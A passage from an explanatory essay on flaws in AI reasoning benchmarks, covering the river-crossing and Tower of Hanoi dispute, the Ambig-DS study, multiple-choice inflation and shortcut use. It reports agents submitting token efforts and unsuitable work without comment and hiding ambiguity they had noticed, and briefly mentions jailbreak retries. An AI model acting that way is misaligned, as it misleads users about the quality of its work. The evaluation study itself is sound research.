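The impossible puzzles were badly posed, and an expert answering them without the answer key would have discovered this. The prompt asked how the group should cross and required a complete list of moves, so it left no proper way to answer "they can't". Lawsen wrote that models had scored zero for correctly recognising unsolvable problems, but gave no example of a model doing so.

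We shouldn't assume that models notice when a problem is unsolvable. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes training meant to help models detect such problems. On one set of logic puzzles, the training raised the detection rate from 36.0% to 47.3%, so even the trained model missed more than half of the unsolvable ones.

The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant his paper, which Claude Opus largely wrote, as a joke and that it contained errors. The objection about river crossing doesn't depend on his credibility, since the proof is easy to check. Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove the puzzles with six or more pairs, and replied that most models had already collapsed on the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves.

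Their reply is strong because the three-pair puzzle has a solution. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles only, using nearly the same prompts and ten attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two. The question was clear enough for a model to answer, so the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others on the same puzzle look like model errors.

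Gemini also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which became the retest's best-known result. It is less impressive than it sounds, because the boat holds two complete pairs and a simple routine solves the puzzle. Two pairs cross and one brings the boat back. After 98 of these round trips, the last two pairs cross together, for a total of 197 crossings, and nobody is ever separated from their partner. No such simple routine works for four or five pairs with a boat for three, and Gemini did worst on those puzzles, especially with five pairs.

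The retest removed the impossible puzzles, but it also added easy ones and used a different model, so it can't show how Apple's models would have done on larger solvable puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues discuss puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-person boat as if they could be solved, which contradicts the rule they gave earlier.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026). On river crossing, four of the models often collapsed at fairly low levels of difficulty, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro held up better. The paper states when its water-jug puzzle can be solved but gives no such condition for river crossing, so anyone using this result should first check that every river-crossing level has a solution.

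### What still failed

The Tower of Hanoi, another of Apple's puzzles, can be solved with any number of disks. The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks and almost never with eight.

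Lawsen blamed the length of the answer. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require, so the limit itself can't explain failures at eight disks. He suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. When Chan repeated the experiment with nine or more disks, Claude often wrote that the task was too long to do by hand. It gave the correct general method and then wrote out a wrong list of moves.

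Small slips might also add up. If each move is right with probability p, the chance of a perfect solution is:

P(success) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

A model that solves the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time should solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time (0.95^(255/31)) if its rate of slips per move stays the same. Claude's accuracy fell much further than that, so something else must have changed as the puzzle grew. Claude may have stopped working carefully, as Chan saw from nine disks up.

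Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but Gemini still failed consistently at around eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues had put the solution method in the prompt, and that didn't help either. The models appear to have the method but to be unable to carry it out reliably over hundreds of steps.

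Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle and reported very high accuracy, though from few trials. Writing the program is a different ability from following it by hand. Shojaee and colleagues compare allowing programs to letting a student use software in an integration exam. Chan answers that he couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake himself, and that a sensible person would write the program. Both have a point, since they disagree about what "reasoning" should mean. The original experiment supports only a narrow claim about carrying out long procedures, not one about reasoning in general.

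### Should the model have noticed?

A model can still respond badly to an unclear question. A good analyst who gets a vague request will ask what the client wants, or at least state an assumption. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do this in data science by taking well-specified tasks from existing benchmarks and removing one essential piece of information from each.

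In 51 tasks, researchers hid which quantity the agent should predict. One task had asked for the number of bicycles hired. The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added an equally plausible "val_2", and asked the agent to "predict value". The five agents submitted predictions for the wrong column in 39–63% of tasks. Someone guessing between two columns would be wrong about half the time, so which column the agents chose is little evidence about their ability. The real failure is that their final answers mentioned the ambiguity in at most 4% of cases, even though their working sometimes showed that they had noticed it.

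In another 61 tasks, the researchers removed the objective, meaning the measure by which they would score the work. An agent asked to find cacti in aerial photographs, for example, no longer knew whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers. The agents submitted unsuitable work without comment in 16–62% of tasks. Some had optimised for a different objective, and others had submitted a token effort, such as the same prediction for every case. In a separate condition, each agent could first ask one question and get a truthful answer:

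| Agent | Wrong objective | Token effort | Total | Total when it could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 8% | 19% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 21% | 39% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 33% | 46% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 13% | 49% | 62% | 46% |

Letting the models ask questions nearly eliminated work towards the wrong objective. It had much less effect on token efforts, which stayed at 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell only from 49% to 46% for GPT-5.4 Nano. A token effort such as a constant prediction is poor work under almost any objective. Missing information therefore explains much of Claude Haiku's total but little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

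The agents were also poor judges of when to ask. When told to ask sparingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for clarification on 94% of the tasks with a hidden target and none of the clear ones, which is close to ideal. But under the same instruction, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing objective. When encouraged to ask, agents also asked about clear tasks, often about style.

Stoisser and colleagues made these tasks ambiguous on purpose, so the percentages don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. In the main condition the agents had no one to ask, but they could have stated their assumption in the final answer. The five agents are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

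A badly posed question should get two scores, one for whether the answer matches the hidden key and one for whether the model pointed out the gap in the question. The first is no evidence about the model's skill at the task, but the second is good evidence about its skill at noticing gaps. Measuring that second skill needs its own sound test, which should include clear questions and give the model credit for not reporting gaps in them.

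### An excuse that no result could disprove

Someone who wants to defend a model can keep rewording a question until the model gets it right, then say that every earlier version was unclear. Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time however the question is worded. Someone who tries ten wordings once each has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Repeated jailbreak attempts can look like a powerful attack for the same reason. If the model fails all ten, the defender can try an eleventh, so no result would count against the model.

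An investigator can tell a bad question from a bad model by deciding in advance what would count as a model error. The investigator names the question's defect, has people who haven't seen the model's answers confirm it, and rewrites the question before running the model again. The new wording then has to work on new questions of the same kind, over many attempts. Cronbach and Meehl asked the same of anyone who reinterprets a test after a bad result. Vendrow and colleagues used a similar check for suspected model errors. They wrote new division problems and found that Claude still rounded up whole numbers.

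The repaired question should also test the same ability. Asking for a program instead of a list of moves makes the Tower of Hanoi much easier, so a success there doesn't show that the original instruction was unclear. If a model succeeds with only one exact phrasing when people would understand several plain ones, its sensitivity to wording is a weakness that users will run into.

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse by adjusting a scenario until a model misbehaves. They need fresh tests for the same reason.

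### Questions that flatter a model

A bad question can also give a model credit it hasn't earned. Ran and colleagues gave models 670 calculation problems from atmospheric science in two formats. In one, the model chose among four options. In the other, it saw no options and had to write a program that computed the answer. To allow for lucky guesses, they corrected the multiple-choice accuracy p:

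corrected accuracy = (p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

They also accepted computed answers within 20% of the right value, so near misses can't explain the gap:

| Model | Multiple choice | Corrected for guessing | Computed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 21.9% |

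Some models calculated a wrong value, noted that it wasn't among the options and picked the nearest one, which was right. Wrong answer keys accounted for part of the gap. The researchers found faults in 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems. Removing those templates raised accuracy by 6–18 points for computed answers but only 2–6 points for multiple choice. A gap of 12–27 points remained. For weaker models, difficulty writing programs may explain some of it.

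The forced choice that made GPT-5.6-Sol fail the electron question can thus rescue a model that has miscalculated.

Models can also find a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without using the ability being tested. Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. The horse had been reading people's faces to know when to stop.

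Mitchell's group tested whether models were using shortcuts in ConceptARC, a simpler version of the coloured-grid puzzles, by asking for the rule as well as the finished grid. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for three leading models of 2025. In the other cases, the models' rule was wrong or fitted the examples using an unintended feature. When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of digits, the models sometimes stated the right rule but still drew the wrong grid. Grading only the grid could therefore overrate the models on digits and underrate them on pictures.

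Leaked answers inflate a model's score most directly, as when GPT-5.2 recalled the name of a software option from the release notes. An investigator can check for this by changing the numbers in a problem so that a memorised answer no longer works. Ran and colleagues did this for 346 problems in their own benchmark, and accuracy hardly changed. This is evidence against simple memorisation of answers, though the models may still have learned the textbook methods unusually well.

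Benchmark makers could prevent many of these problems, but the review by Bean and colleagues suggests that few take all the necessary steps. Its 29 expert reviewers found that only 16% of the benchmarks they examined from leading machine learning and language processing conferences used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without these, a two-point difference between models may be due to chance.

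The review makes eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define what they want to measure, keep unrelated demands out of the task, and choose questions that represent the whole ability. They should acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse and prepare for leaked answers. They should also compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors, and explain why the score supports their claim. The error analysis should include a sample of answers marked right, because correct answers reached by shortcuts or lucky guesses don't appear among the failures.
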